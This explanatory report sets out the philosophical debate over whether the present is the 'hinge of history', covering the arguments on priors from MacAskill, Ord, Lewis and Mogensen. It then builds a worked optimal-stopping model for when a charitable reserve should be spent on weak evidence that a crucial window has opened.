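# Saving resources for a rare crucial moment or acting now: when a weak signal should trigger spending

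## What is the choice between saving for a crucial moment and acting now?

People and organisations that want to do as much good as they can with limited resources can save for a crucial moment, holding back money, staff or expertise in ordinary times and spending heavily when they think an unusually important period has come. The alternative is to spend resources as they arrive, on the best opportunities available at the time. Philosophers and donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, have debated the choice for years. Much of the difficulty is that people living through an important period may have only weak evidence that it is one.

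The trustees of a $10 million charitable fund can spend it this decade or keep it for a later decade that may matter more. At most times the money would do a modest amount of good, but occasionally there may be a *crucial window*, a limited period in which each dollar does far more good than usual, perhaps because a new danger is still small enough to contain. If the trustees spend the money now, they will have nothing left for a window that opens in forty years, but if they wait, they may fail to recognise the window or lose the money before it opens. The money they hold back is their *reserve*. A *false alarm* is when they spend it on a signal but no window is open, and a *missed window* is one that passes before they spend it.

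### Parfit's claim and MacAskill's definition

The debate grew out of a claim by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He cited the pace of scientific and technological change over the last two centuries and the powers people would soon have over their surroundings and their successors. He thought that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at Oxford he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, the present may be the most critical part of the universe's history.

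Parfit asserted this in his books without arguing for it. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the claim is very probably false. He revised the case in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), a working paper that became a book chapter in 2022. He knew of two views that might support Parfit. The first is that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to avoid doing so, and that the risk of extinction will fall once wisdom catches up or people settle other planets. The second, which he links to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that some invention, most likely artificial intelligence beyond the human level, will soon let whoever controls it lock in their values for the rest of history.

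"Most important time" can mean many things, and MacAskill chose a meaning that bears on whether to spend or save. The *influentialness* of a time is the expected good from spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. Expected good is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In MacAskill's example, a donor's best option today yields 1 unit of value. A later person who could receive the money has a 50% chance of an option worth 2 units and a 50% chance of one worth 0.5. Passing the money on therefore has an expected value of 1.25 units, so the donor should do that. If the chance of the better option were only 10%, the expected value would be 0.65 units, and the donor should spend the money now (both expected values are this report's calculations from his numbers).

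The definition depends on what people at the time can know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the species but had no way of knowing it. He would call that moment pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not turn resources into expected good. Similarly, he would prefer that a well-educated European of 1600 had passed money on to us, because that person did not know of most threats to human survival and held moral beliefs that MacAskill deplores. Influentialness also differs between people alive at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic cannot reach the opportunities that might make the present special, so the chapter assesses particular people at particular times, not just the times themselves.

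Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, finds important ambiguities in this definition and criticises both of MacAskill's main arguments. Under the definition, a crucial window need not be a time of high influentialness. If nobody can tell that the window is open, nobody knows to aim resources at it, and the expected good of spending them is not much above normal.

### Priors, posteriors and the strength of evidence

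The *prior*, written *p*, is the probability that a given period is a crucial window before anyone has seen the evidence of that period. The *posterior*, *q*, is the same probability afterwards. The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of the evidence: it is how many times likelier the evidence is if the period is a crucial window than if it is not. Bayes' rule connects them, most simply in terms of odds:

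posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose the prior probability that the decade is a crucial window is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, and the trustees see evidence that is ten times as likely in a crucial window as outside one. The odds become 10 to 999, which is a probability of 10/1,009, or just under 1% (own arithmetic). A crucial window is now almost ten times as probable as before, but there is still about a 99% chance that the decade is an ordinary one.

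MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual 0.05 threshold of statistical significance corresponds, on reasonable assumptions, to a Bayes factor of about 3, while a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". In 2019 he guessed that the evidence for our own century being the most influential has a factor of 100 at most. People would almost certainly see signs of this if it were true, but they might also see them if it were false, with a probability of perhaps 0.01. The 0.01 figure assumes that people had such strong-seeming evidence in only one of the past hundred centuries. He thinks this is conservative, because the Reformation, the birth of several religions and both world wars might have provided such evidence. The chapter also cites Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

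Evidence can be "decisive" on the statisticians' scale and still leave a claim very improbable. A Bayes factor of 100, for example, raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the prior, and the philosopher Toby Ord, replying to the same post, defended a prior thousands of times higher than MacAskill's.

### Lewis's argument for a reserve

Gregory Lewis, another commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, accepted the low prior and concluded that even people who do live at a hinge of history should not believe that they do, because the evidence available to them is likely to be too weak to overcome that prior. This is a problem for the plan of investing for posterity, which seems to rely on later generations reliably recognizing when their moment has come. Lewis saw reason to doubt that they could, suggesting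 that history may be "underpowered" for such inferences, like a drug trial with too few patients.

He then offered what he called an intuition about the best strategy. He gave it in a few sentences, and some of the steps below are implicit in them:

1. Crucial moments occur from time to time, and resources do far more good in them than at other times.
2. Such moments are rare, so the prior for any particular decade is very low.
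3. Evidence available at the time is scant, and later generations may never learn to recognise these moments reliably.
4. Partial evidence does sometimes appear. It lifts the probability well above its usual level, and the agent does not expect to see the probability so high again for a long time.
5. An agent can keep resources safe and usable over the long gaps between such signals.

Conclusion: the agent should husband resources and spend them disproportionately when there is some, but not decisive, evidence that a crucial moment has come.

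In Lewis's illustration, the prior probability that the present decade is the crucial one is one in a million, and the evidence suggests 1%. He wrote that if people do not expect to be that confident again for another millennium, perhaps they should "drop everything to work on it".

The evidence in this illustration is much stronger than it sounds. Moving from one in a million to 1% takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000, a hundred times the figure MacAskill allowed; with a factor of 100, the posterior would be only 1 in 10,000 (own arithmetic). Lewis's "some (but not decisive)" therefore fits the posterior but not the Bayes factor. An agent who starts from a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs a factor of only 10 to reach 1%. If evidence at the time really is as scant as Lewis supposes, his rule will rarely help anyone whose prior is one in a million, and the argument works better with a higher prior.

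The argument does not always favour saving. Lewis says his strategy might amount to "monomaniacal work on immediate challenges", depending on how common probable false alarms are and how reliably people can look after resources for long periods. On this reasoning, a donor who already has a rare signal should be spending.

Each step raises a question. How rare crucial moments are is a question about priors, and the forum discussion produced very different answers. "Some evidence" has to be replaced by a definite *trigger*, a level of evidence at which the agent spends, and the right level depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with missing a crucial moment. Whether saved resources will last depends partly on investment returns and partly on theft, collapse and successors with other aims. Lewis's sketch also includes only one agent, whereas a real donor has to consider others who may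 be saving for the same moment or may already have funded the best projects. Finally, the sketch assumes that a reserve will actually be spent in response to a weak signal, which the history of real reserves can help to check.

### MacAskill's two replies

In the first of his two replies to Lewis, MacAskill addressed the pessimism about later generations. He wrote that we should be uncertain about how confident people could ever justifiably be that they live at the hinge. If our own credence is low, the chance that someone will later have a much higher, justified credence should be the significant consideration. He could imagine evidence that would make him highly confident, at least if he set aside worries about living in a simulation.

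The chapter uses an example to show why even a chance of better judgement has value. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right use for a unit of resources, which is worth 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong, and some future person has an 80% chance. Passing the resources on raises the expected value from 0.6 to 0.8, so the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to do it. This is compatible with spending on a partial signal in Lewis's case, but it means that an agent who sees a 1% signal has to consider how likely a 20% or 50% signal is later, and should save more the more likely that is.

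In his second reply, MacAskill conceded that what Lewis said would make sense if one held those credences. But he found it hard to imagine a realistic situation in which he gave this decade a 1% chance of being the hinge and was confident that the chance would be much lower for all of the next 99 decades.

Lewis's figures make the situation less strange than it looks. If every decade has a prior of one in a million and the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, the posteriors must average one in a million over many decades. A posterior of 1% can then occur in at most one decade in 10,000, or once in 100,000 years (own arithmetic). An agent who has just seen one therefore has good reason to expect lower posteriors for the next millennium. The same calculation also weakens the first reply, since a 50% signal could occur at most once in five million years, and few reserves will last that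 long.

All of this assumes that the prior is the same for every decade and that evidence about one decade has no bearing on the next. MacAskill did not explain why he doubted the numbers, but this assumption is a likely reason. Anything that suggests the 2020s might be crucial, such as a dangerous technology, will usually make the 2030s and 2040s look more dangerous too. The signal then stays high for many decades, and an agent can wait for better information without immediately losing the chance to act. MacAskill's doubt is strong when signals are long and connected like this, and the agent has to decide how to spread spending over those decades. Lewis's strategy fits best when signals are brief and unconnected.

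### Three claims to keep apart

Three different claims are easy to confuse: that this is the most influential time ever, that it is more influential than any time the reserve can reach, and that one should spend the reserve now. Each needs different evidence.

MacAskill mainly argues against the claim that this is the most influential time ever. His chapter states the claim as the view that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. This compares the present with the whole past and with futures millions of years away. A donor doesn't need much of that comparison, because nobody can send money to the past, and money may not survive for a million years.

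Lewis made that point in the comments. MacAskill credits him with it and considers a restricted version that covers only the people who will live in the next 1,000 years. He finds this version far more plausible but still unlikely, because the features that make our time unusual, such as rapid growth and life on a single planet, would plausibly make any time in the next few centuries about as influential as today. In *Summary*, a digest of the chapter for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Harris notes that such weaker claims need less evidence but also have less evidence to support them.

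The restricted claim is about expected good, so an agent can accept it while being 99% sure that no crucial window is open. Suppose a unit of resources does 1,000 units of good inside a window and 1 outside. If the agent's posterior probability of being in a window is 1%, spending the unit now has an expected value of about 11 (own arithmetic). If the agent is unlikely to have a posterior as high as 1% in any later decade within reach, the present is the most influential time available to that agent, even though it is very probably an ordinary decade. Another commenter on the 2019 post came close to saying this, arguing that what matters for decisions is how much leverage people in each century will think they have when they get there.

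Even that does not settle whether to spend. A donor who thinks the present is twice as influential as any later time may still do better by waiting, if the fund will triple in value before the next good opportunity. Spending now may also be right even if the next century will be twice as influential, because a fund with only a 40% chance of lasting until then has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 1 if spent now (own arithmetic). In a related case from Lewis, the risk of extinction is 1% this century and 10% in the next. He says one should probably spend somewhat more on the first century than its own risk would suggest, since reaching the second depends on surviving the first. With his figures the correction is small, because there is a 99% chance of reaching the second century, but it grows with the earlier risk.

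In a footnote to the 2019 post, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential century somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". The chapter gives no such figures, an omission that *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* describes as regrettable. Even so, MacAskill thought it plausible that altruists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the claim were true, whether their credence in it was 30% or just 0.1%. In the comments, he favoured a mixture of near-term and long-term work. Lewis would consider dropping everything at a probability of 1%, the top of MacAskill's range, but Lewis's figure is for a decade and MacAskill's is for a century.

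## How unlikely is it that the present is the crucial moment?

Lewis's case for a reserve starts from MacAskill's low prior. In the same discussion, Toby Ord defended a prior as high as 1 in 20, while MacAskill used 1 in 100,000 in his post and went as low as one in a million trillion in the later chapter. Part of this spread comes from disagreement about how to reason without evidence. The rest arises because the figures are probabilities of different things, only some of which matter to someone holding a reserve.

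### The base-rate argument

MacAskill takes his prior from the *self-sampling assumption*, which Nick Bostrom named. Before considering any evidence about their own position, an agent who follows it reasons as if they were drawn at random from all the people who ever exist. If *m* people out of *n* have some property, the prior probability of being one of them is *m/n*. In MacAskill's example, a person in Scotland has a prior of 100 in 5.4 million of being among the country's 100 funniest people. Only one century can be the most influential, so if civilisation lasts *n* centuries, each has a prior of 1/*n*.

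In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill roughly estimated *n*, the number of centuries civilisation will last. Stars will stop forming naturally in about a trillion years, and he gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting until then. That chance alone makes the expected future at least 100 million years, or a million centuries. Late centuries have fewer people after them to affect, so he considered only the first tenth of that future, which gave a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this century is the most influential. He called the argument very rough and asked for more work on the prior because the conclusion depends on it so heavily.

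The chapter counts people instead of centuries, so the claim is now that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. MacAskill estimates that a trillion trillion people will come after us if people settle a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way. The prior probability of this claim is then one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, it is still one in 100 million.

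The evidence then has to overcome the prior. With the post's prior of 1 in 100,000 and MacAskill's guess of 0.01 for the chance of false signs, Bayes' rule gives

posterior = (1 × 0.00001) / (1 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

Out of 100,000 centuries, one is the real hinge and about 1,000 others look the same to the people living in them (own arithmetic). Raising the probability that the present is the hinge to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10,000 starting from the post's prior, and about 10 million starting from the chapter's. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more weight than one well-run trial, which has a Bayes factor of about 3.

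The 0.01 rate of false signs is a guess, and historical evidence cannot improve it much. Even if no century in the past 10,000 years had offered such signs, a hundred centuries are too few to show that the rate is far below 1 in 100. Evidence for a much larger Bayes factor has to come from the details of the present case, such as how a particular weapon works.

A low prior is not always an obstacle to belief. Anyone who deals out a shuffled pack of cards sees a sequence whose prior probability was about 1 in 10^68, and can reasonably believe it. But MacAskill argues that the hinge claim is also "fishy". If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, the dealer should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack, because that is a fairly plausible explanation on which perfect order is likely. For the hinge claim, the rival explanation is that we are reasoning badly. People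 notice the events around them more than past or future ones, and those who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high. People have also overrated the dangers of new technology before, and the post's examples include trains, bicycles and nuclear power. Another rival explanation is that we live in a simulation, but MacAskill prefers the explanation that we are reasoning badly. This test overlaps with the 0.01 in the calculation, since both concern how often the signs would appear if the claim were false. An agent who has already allowed for poor reasoning in the Bayes factor should not lower the claim's probability for it again.

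MacAskill thinks the best argument on the other side comes from economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth as fast as today's must therefore be confined to a short stretch of history. He reasons that someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a stretch should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within the present 10,000 years. Dividing that 10% equally among the hundred centuries gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the post's prior (own arithmetic). MacAskill replies that fast growth does not distinguish this century from the others in the next few millennia.

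### Ord's declining prior

Ord agreed that the available evidence probably could not overcome a prior of 1 in 100,000. He rejected the prior. The future has no known end, and he thinks that in such cases the probability should fall off with distance, whereas MacAskill picked an end point and spread the probability evenly up to it. There is also a reason particular to this subject. Extinction, or a permanent lock-in of someone's values, can happen only once, and an early one rules out any later one. Suppose that every century which begins without such an event has the same chance *h* of producing it. The chance that the event first comes in century *n* is

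*h* × (1 − *h*)^(*n* − 1)

With *h* at 1%, this is 1% for the first century, 0.37% for the hundredth and 0.00004% for the thousandth (own arithmetic).

Nobody knows *h*. Laplace's rule of succession treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first, then updates on what has happened so far. After *n* periods without the event, the chance of it in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 1/(2*n* + 2). If no such event has happened in the roughly 2,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has existed, the chance of one in the coming century is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 with the Jeffreys prior.

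Ord then argued that history should be measured in lives rather than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century amounts to about a twentieth of human history. This raises the chance that it is the crucial one to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 under the variant. Another commenter noted that counting years of life instead of lives would raise the chance again, to between 1 in 7 and 1 in 14.

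Ord argued that MacAskill's conclusion fails under a reasonable change of prior, and even under doubt about which prior to use. He did not claim that his own prior was objectively the best. If an agent gives Ord's 1 in 20 a weight of 10% and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 a weight of 90%, the mixture comes to about 1 in 200 (own arithmetic).

MacAskill answered that the two priors belong to different claims. Ord's concerns a lock-in or extinction happening this century, while his own concerns this being the time when a person can do the most good. A lock-in might be likely and yet beyond anyone's power to influence, in which case it would be better to save. When he applied Ord's rule to his own claim, he got odd results. The first person ever born would have to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person who will ever live, even while knowing that billions would probably follow. The probabilities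 also fail to sum to one. If history contains just three people, the total probability that one of them is the most influential comes out as

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

although one of them must be.

The missing quarter is the probability that none of the three lives contains the event (own arithmetic). That makes sense for a lock-in, which may never happen, but not for "most influential", because somebody has to be. The example therefore shows where Ord's rule applies but does not refute it. Ord similarly said he would use the rule only where the total population is radically uncertain or where an early event rules out later ones.

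The choice of starting date is a more serious difficulty. Laplace's rule gives a probability of more than 1 in 5 for the next century if we count from the industrial revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, but about 1 in 100 if we count from 10,000 years ago (own arithmetic). In the comments on the 2019 post, Ord conceded that an unclear starting date causes trouble, but replied that counting lives reduces the problem because populations were small for so long. This works for early starting dates, such as the origin of the genus *Homo*, which add few lives, but not for late ones, which leave out most of the people who have ever lived.

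MacAskill also worried that the rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of Kantian values, of fascist values and of any values at all, which cannot be right. Ord suggested first estimating how long each event would take to reach a 50% chance of happening, then using Laplace's rule only to update that estimate on the time already elapsed. This removes the inconsistency, but the figure of 1 in 20 then depends on a judgement about timescales as well as the rule.

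As Ord admitted in the thread, his own prior implies, by Laplace's rule, that the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event was only 1 in 2,001. An agent who was unsure between the two priors at the start should treat those centuries without the event as evidence against Ord's. If time is measured in lives, which gives twenty past periods instead of 2,000, this reduces the 10% weight on Ord's prior in the mixture above to about 0.5%, and the mixture's probability from 1 in 200 to roughly 1 in 4,000 (own arithmetic). Ord agreed that mixing the priors in this way would lessen or eliminate the effect he had described.

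Ord countered that MacAskill's method proves too much, because it leaves almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century. Yet the assumption behind it, a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction within a hundred years. By the end, Ord was mainly defending the weaker view that the prior should decline over time in some way. MacAskill accepted that earlier people deserve more weight, but thought Ord's rule was too extreme because it gives equal probability to each tenfold stretch of time. Ord acknowledged that from this position neither of them could win the argument on priors alone. In the chapter, MacAskill put the proposal in a footnote and called it a red herring, which leaves the most important input to his argument largely undefended.

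### Population and pre-emption

Carl Shulman, whom MacAskill credits as an influence on the post, gave two reasons to expect the best opportunities to come early. Both reasons hold whichever formula one prefers.

One consideration is population, because a single person or a fixed sum becomes a smaller share of the whole as the number of people grows. Suppose that settling the solar system and settling other galaxies are about equally likely to bring a lock-in, but that the later era has billions of times more people. The later era then has almost no chance of being the one in which a unit of resources does the most good. MacAskill called this a really important comment and said he should have included such considerations. He added that a small population does not make earlier dates any better if people cannot affect the long-run future until some distant date.

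The other reason is *pre-emption*, meaning that a permanent outcome leaves nothing for later windows to decide. Shulman imagined a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that civilisation either dies out or becomes locked in. At that rate, the probability that neither has happened is about 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years and 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand (own arithmetic). An agent should discount a distant window accordingly, because the outcome will probably be settled by then.

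Pre-emption applies only to windows that can end in something permanent. Lewis's argument also covers lesser windows, such as the early stage of a danger that would do great but not permanent harm, and these can recur. "Early" also includes times that are already over. Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for direct work on long-run risks, because so few people were doing it then.

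### Mogensen's objection

Mogensen's reply, which he announced in 2023 as forthcoming in *Analysis*, rejects a different premise, that the hinge claim includes an astronomically large future population. MacAskill included this in his definition, and in a correction to the post he explained that his prior was the probability of both living in the most influential century and having an enormous future ahead. Mogensen reads Parfit as saying that the hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. On MacAskill's version, anyone who knew the claim was true would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century, because humanity would be certain to survive.

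Mogensen's repair is to require only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. The low prior then disappears. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions. For each possible value *n*, the self-sampling prior of being among the million most influential of them is 1/*n*, and averaging over the possible values gives

E(1/*N*) = Σ (1/*n*) × P(*N* = *n*)

The average of 1/*N* can be much larger than 1/E(*N*), the reciprocal of the expected number. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that civilisation lasts a million centuries. The expected number of centuries is about 900,000, and its reciprocal is close to one in a million. But the average of 1/*N* is just above 10%, because if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one remaining (own arithmetic). In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance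 that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

William Kiely, whom Mogensen credits, had made the same point in a comment on the 2019 post. He calculated that a 1% risk of extinction per century, over a thousand possible centuries, gives a prior of about 4.65% that the present century is more influential than any later one. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the announcement of Mogensen's paper, included past people in the count and got a figure below 0.987%.

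MacAskill accepted Kiely's correction but not the conclusion. He argued that averaging raises the prior mainly through cases in which the future is short, and that being the most influential person in a small history matters much less than being the most influential in a vast one. He preferred to assume a vast future, which holds nearly all the value, and set the prior on that assumption. Kiely replied that the future may be short because people failed at something they could have done. If humanity soon faces one great obstacle, and would flourish for billions of years after overcoming it, then the people who fail to overcome it had as much influence as anyone could have.

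Kiely's reply seems right only when the extinction is avoidable. If nobody can prevent it, the final century contains no crucial window, however high it ranks among the centuries that remain. A donor should therefore count only the part of the extinction risk that resources can change, but E(1/*N*) includes all of it.

Another commenter objected similarly that Ord's prior gives a fair chance of high influence if the future is short, but still a tiny chance if it is long. Ord replied that under such a prior, a future ten times larger is correspondingly less likely, so each order of magnitude adds the same amount to the expected population. The commenter compared this to the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff, and noted that the result is sensitive to any cap on the size of the future. Ord had already acknowledged that it might be.

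### Comparing only the times a reserve can reach

Counting only the people who have lived so far could still give a low prior. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Like Lewis, Mogensen sets this argument aside, because the past matters to the decision only as evidence about the future. He adds that MacAskill himself believes the present is more influential than any earlier time.

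The restricted version of MacAskill's claim covers the next 1,000 years, his rough guess at how far into the future resources can be passed. If every period is equally likely to be the crucial one, a given century has a prior of 1 in 10 and a given decade 1 in 100 (own arithmetic). *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* supposes that donors should spend during one 20-year period in the millennium and save during the rest. The chance that the present falls in that period is then 1 in 50, which justifies scepticism, but not overwhelming scepticism. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 would raise the chance to about 17%, and a factor of 100 to about 67% (own arithmetic). Evidence that fits every part of the millennium equally well, such as fast growth, would not raise it.

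| Approach | Claim that the prior concerns | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each century | This is the most influential century of a very long future | 1 in 100,000 |
| Equal chance for each person, 100 trillion to come | We are among the million most influential people ever | 1 in 100 million |
| Ord's declining prior, counted in centuries | A lock-in or extinction comes this century | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 |
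| Ord's declining prior, counted in lives | The same | 1 in 20 to 1 in 40 |
| Average over possible futures, 1% extinction risk per century | This is the most influential century still to come | about 1 in 20 |
| Next 1,000 years only | We are in the one 20-year period for spending | 1 in 50 |

The figure in the last row assumes that the millennium contains a period worth saving for. Some decade in the next thousand years must be the best one for spending, but it may be hardly better than the rest, in which case it is not a crucial window. The prior *p* in Lewis's argument depends on how many crucial windows there are. If there is one chance in ten that the millennium contains a single window lasting a decade, the prior for any given decade is 1 in 1,000. If it contains ten such windows, the prior is 1 in 10 (own arithmetic). Estimating the number of windows requires a view about what makes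 resources unusually effective and how often those conditions occur, which the self-sampling assumption does not provide.

Over the next ten centuries, the shape of the prior makes little difference. If the chances are equal, the first century receives 10% of the probability that falls in that period. It receives about 14% by Ord's rule, if every century adds the same number of lives, and about 15% with Shulman's yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 (own arithmetic). The large disagreement is over the total. The post's prior gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the most influential century falls within the next ten, while Ord's gives about a 1 in 3 chance of a lock-in or extinction in that time. A donor who accepts the post's figure has little reason to save for the most influential century, so a reserve makes sense only if lesser opportunities are much more common. Ord's figure gives a donor something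 to save for, but it also implies a chance of nearly 1 in 20, before seeing any evidence, that the lock-in or extinction will come this century.

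## How strong must a signal be before the reserve is spent?

Priors describe how often crucial windows open, but the trustees of the $10 million fund have to act in a particular decade, after evidence has moved the probability of a window to, for example, 0.2%, 1% or 30%. Lewis's partial evidence could mean any of these. To find a definite trigger for spending, the trustees have to compare what the money would do now with what it could do later.

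### Spending the whole fund at once

In the simplest version, the trustees look at the evidence each decade, form a posterior, and either spend the entire fund or keep all of it until the next decade, when they will see new evidence and face the same choice. Each dollar does the same amount of good however many they spend at once. They should spend if they expect that to do at least as much good as waiting and choosing well later.

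A unit of resources does *V* units of good inside a crucial window and *v* outside one. With a posterior of *q*, the expected good from spending the unit now is

*qV* + (1 − *q*)*v* = *v* + *q*(*V* − *v*)

The *value of waiting*, *W*, is the expected good from keeping the unit and following the best rule from then on. By the next decade the unit has turned into β units, where the *retention factor* β combines investment growth, the risk of loss and falling returns to spending. The trustees will then see a new posterior, *q*′, and take the better of their two options. So

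*W* = β × E[max(*v* + *q*′(*V* − *v*), *W*)]

where E is the average over the posteriors they might see. *W* appears on both sides because the trustees will face the same problem in every later decade. They should spend now if *v* + *q*(*V* − *v*) is at least *W*, and solving for *q* gives the trigger:

*q** = (*W* − *v*)/(*V* − *v*)

Whether 1% is enough depends on *W*, which depends on the signals still to come. The current posterior does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose ordinary spending does no good (*v* = 0), so the trigger is *W*/*V*, and β is 0.98 per decade. If the best signal that ever appears is 1%, and it appears in one decade in 100, the trigger is about 0.3% and the trustees should spend on that signal. If a 99% signal appears in one decade in 20, the trigger is about 70%, and they should let even a 50% signal pass (own arithmetic). As long as β is below 1, the trigger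 is below the best signal the trustees expect, because once that signal arrives, waiting cannot bring anything better.

A case between these two shows how the calculation works. Keep *v* at 0, and suppose that a 1% signal comes in one decade in 100 and a 50% signal in one decade in 500, while every other decade has a posterior of zero. Windows then open in 0.11% of decades, or about once in 9,000 years. The trustees can either spend on whichever signal comes first or hold out for a 50% signal. If they spend on either signal,

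*W* = β(0.01 × 0.01*V* + 0.002 × 0.5*V* + 0.988*W*), which gives *W* = 0.0011β*V*/(1 − 0.988β)

and if they hold out for the 50% signal,

*W* = β(0.002 × 0.5*V* + 0.998*W*), which gives *W* = 0.001β*V*/(1 − 0.998β)

With β at 0.9, the two rules are worth 0.0089*V* and 0.0088*V*. The value of waiting is the larger of the two, so the trigger is about 0.9% and a 1% signal justifies spending. With β at 0.98, the rules are worth 0.034*V* and 0.045*V*. This raises the trigger to about 4.5%, so the trustees should not spend on a 1% signal (own arithmetic).

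A small difference in yearly rates can move β from 0.9 to 0.98. If investments grow by 5% a year, β is 0.9 when the fund loses about 5.8% a year to everything else, and 0.98 when it loses about 5.0%. The table gives the trigger for other values (own calculations).

| Retention factor per decade (β) | Yearly loss, with 5% growth | Trigger (*q**) | Spend on a 1% signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.1% | Yes |
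| 0.9 | 5.8% | 0.9% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 5.2% | 1.8% | No |
| 0.98 | 5.0% | 4.5% | No |
| 0.99 | 4.9% | 8.3% | No |

The advice changes at a yearly loss of about 5.65%. Nobody can estimate a fund's risk of theft, collapse or capture over many centuries to within half a percentage point, so on these assumptions nobody can know whether a 1% signal is strong enough. If losses fall below about 4.8% a year, β exceeds 1 and the model breaks down, because each further decade of delay adds value and the model implies that the trustees should never spend. Returns to spending must eventually fall enough to bring β back below 1, since a fund that grew for long enough would have more money than it could usefully spend.

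Spending on a 1% signal by mistake does much more harm than ignoring it by mistake. If β is 0.9 and the trustees ignore the signal, they give up about 11% of the good they could have expected at that point. If β is 0.98 and they spend, they give up about 78%. Trustees who thought the two values equally likely should therefore wait (own arithmetic). Without the example's occasional 50% signal, spending on the 1% signal would be right at either value.

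### Whether to hold a reserve at all

Setting *v* to zero makes waiting look better than it is, because the trustees then give up nothing by holding the money. If ordinary spending does some good, a reserve is worth holding only when *W* exceeds *v*. Otherwise the trigger is zero or negative, and the trustees should spend at once, whatever the evidence.

There is a simple test for this. Suppose the trustees see no sign of a window and put the posterior at zero. They can spend now and get *v*, or they can wait one decade and then spend regardless. Because posteriors average out to the prior *p* over many decades, the second plan has an expected value of β(*v* + *p*(*V* − *v*)). If it beats *v*, a reserve is worthwhile, and if it does not, no cleverer rule for waiting will beat *v* either. Rearranged, the condition is

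*p*(*V*/*v* − 1) > (1 − β)/β

In the worked example *p* is 0.0011. When β is 0.9, a reserve is therefore justified only if money does at least 102 times as much good inside a window as outside one. When β is 0.98, the required ratio is about 20. If the true ratio is 100, trustees with a β of 0.9 should not keep a reserve. Trustees with a β of 0.98 should keep one, but their trigger is about 3.5% instead of 4.5%, because waiting is now worth less (own arithmetic).

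This test is much harder to pass in Lewis's illustration, where a 1% signal can come in at most one decade in 10,000. With *v* at zero and β at 0.98, the trigger is only about 1 in 20,000. A 1% signal is 200 times that, so Lewis is right that the agent should drop everything. But an agent who had no signal yet would have reason to save for one only if resources did more than 20,000 times as much good inside a window as outside (own arithmetic). Because rarity strengthens the case for spending on a signal but weakens the case for saving for one, Lewis's advice to spend is easier to defend than his advice to save beforehand. The advice to spend applies equally to someone who has money for other reasons.

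Keeping a reserve also makes sense only if the evidence varies over time. If the evidence is so poor that it never changes the trustees' estimate of whether a crucial moment has arrived, all decades look alike and waiting only shrinks the fund. The trustees should then spend immediately, however much good money does in a crucial moment. Lewis's doubt that people will ever recognise these moments reliably is compatible with keeping a reserve if it means that the signals will be weak, but supports spending now if it means that there will be none.

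### The same problem in job search

Mathematicians call this kind of problem *optimal stopping*: someone sees a series of options one at a time and has to decide when to take one and stop looking. Economists use it to explain how unemployed people choose jobs. In the basic model of McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, a worker pays a cost *c* in each period and receives one job offer, drawn at random from a known distribution of wages. The best policy is to accept any offer at or above a single critical value, ε, and to reject everything below it. That value satisfies

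*c* = ∫ (*x* − ε) φ(*x*) d*x*, taken over all offers *x* above ε

where φ(*x*) is the probability density of an offer of *x*. The left side is the cost of getting one more offer, and the right side is the expected gain from it. The trustees pay no fee for another signal, but the fund shrinks while they wait. Their equation for *W* can take the same form:

(1 − β)*W* = β × E[max(*v* + *q*′(*V* − *v*) − *W*, 0)]

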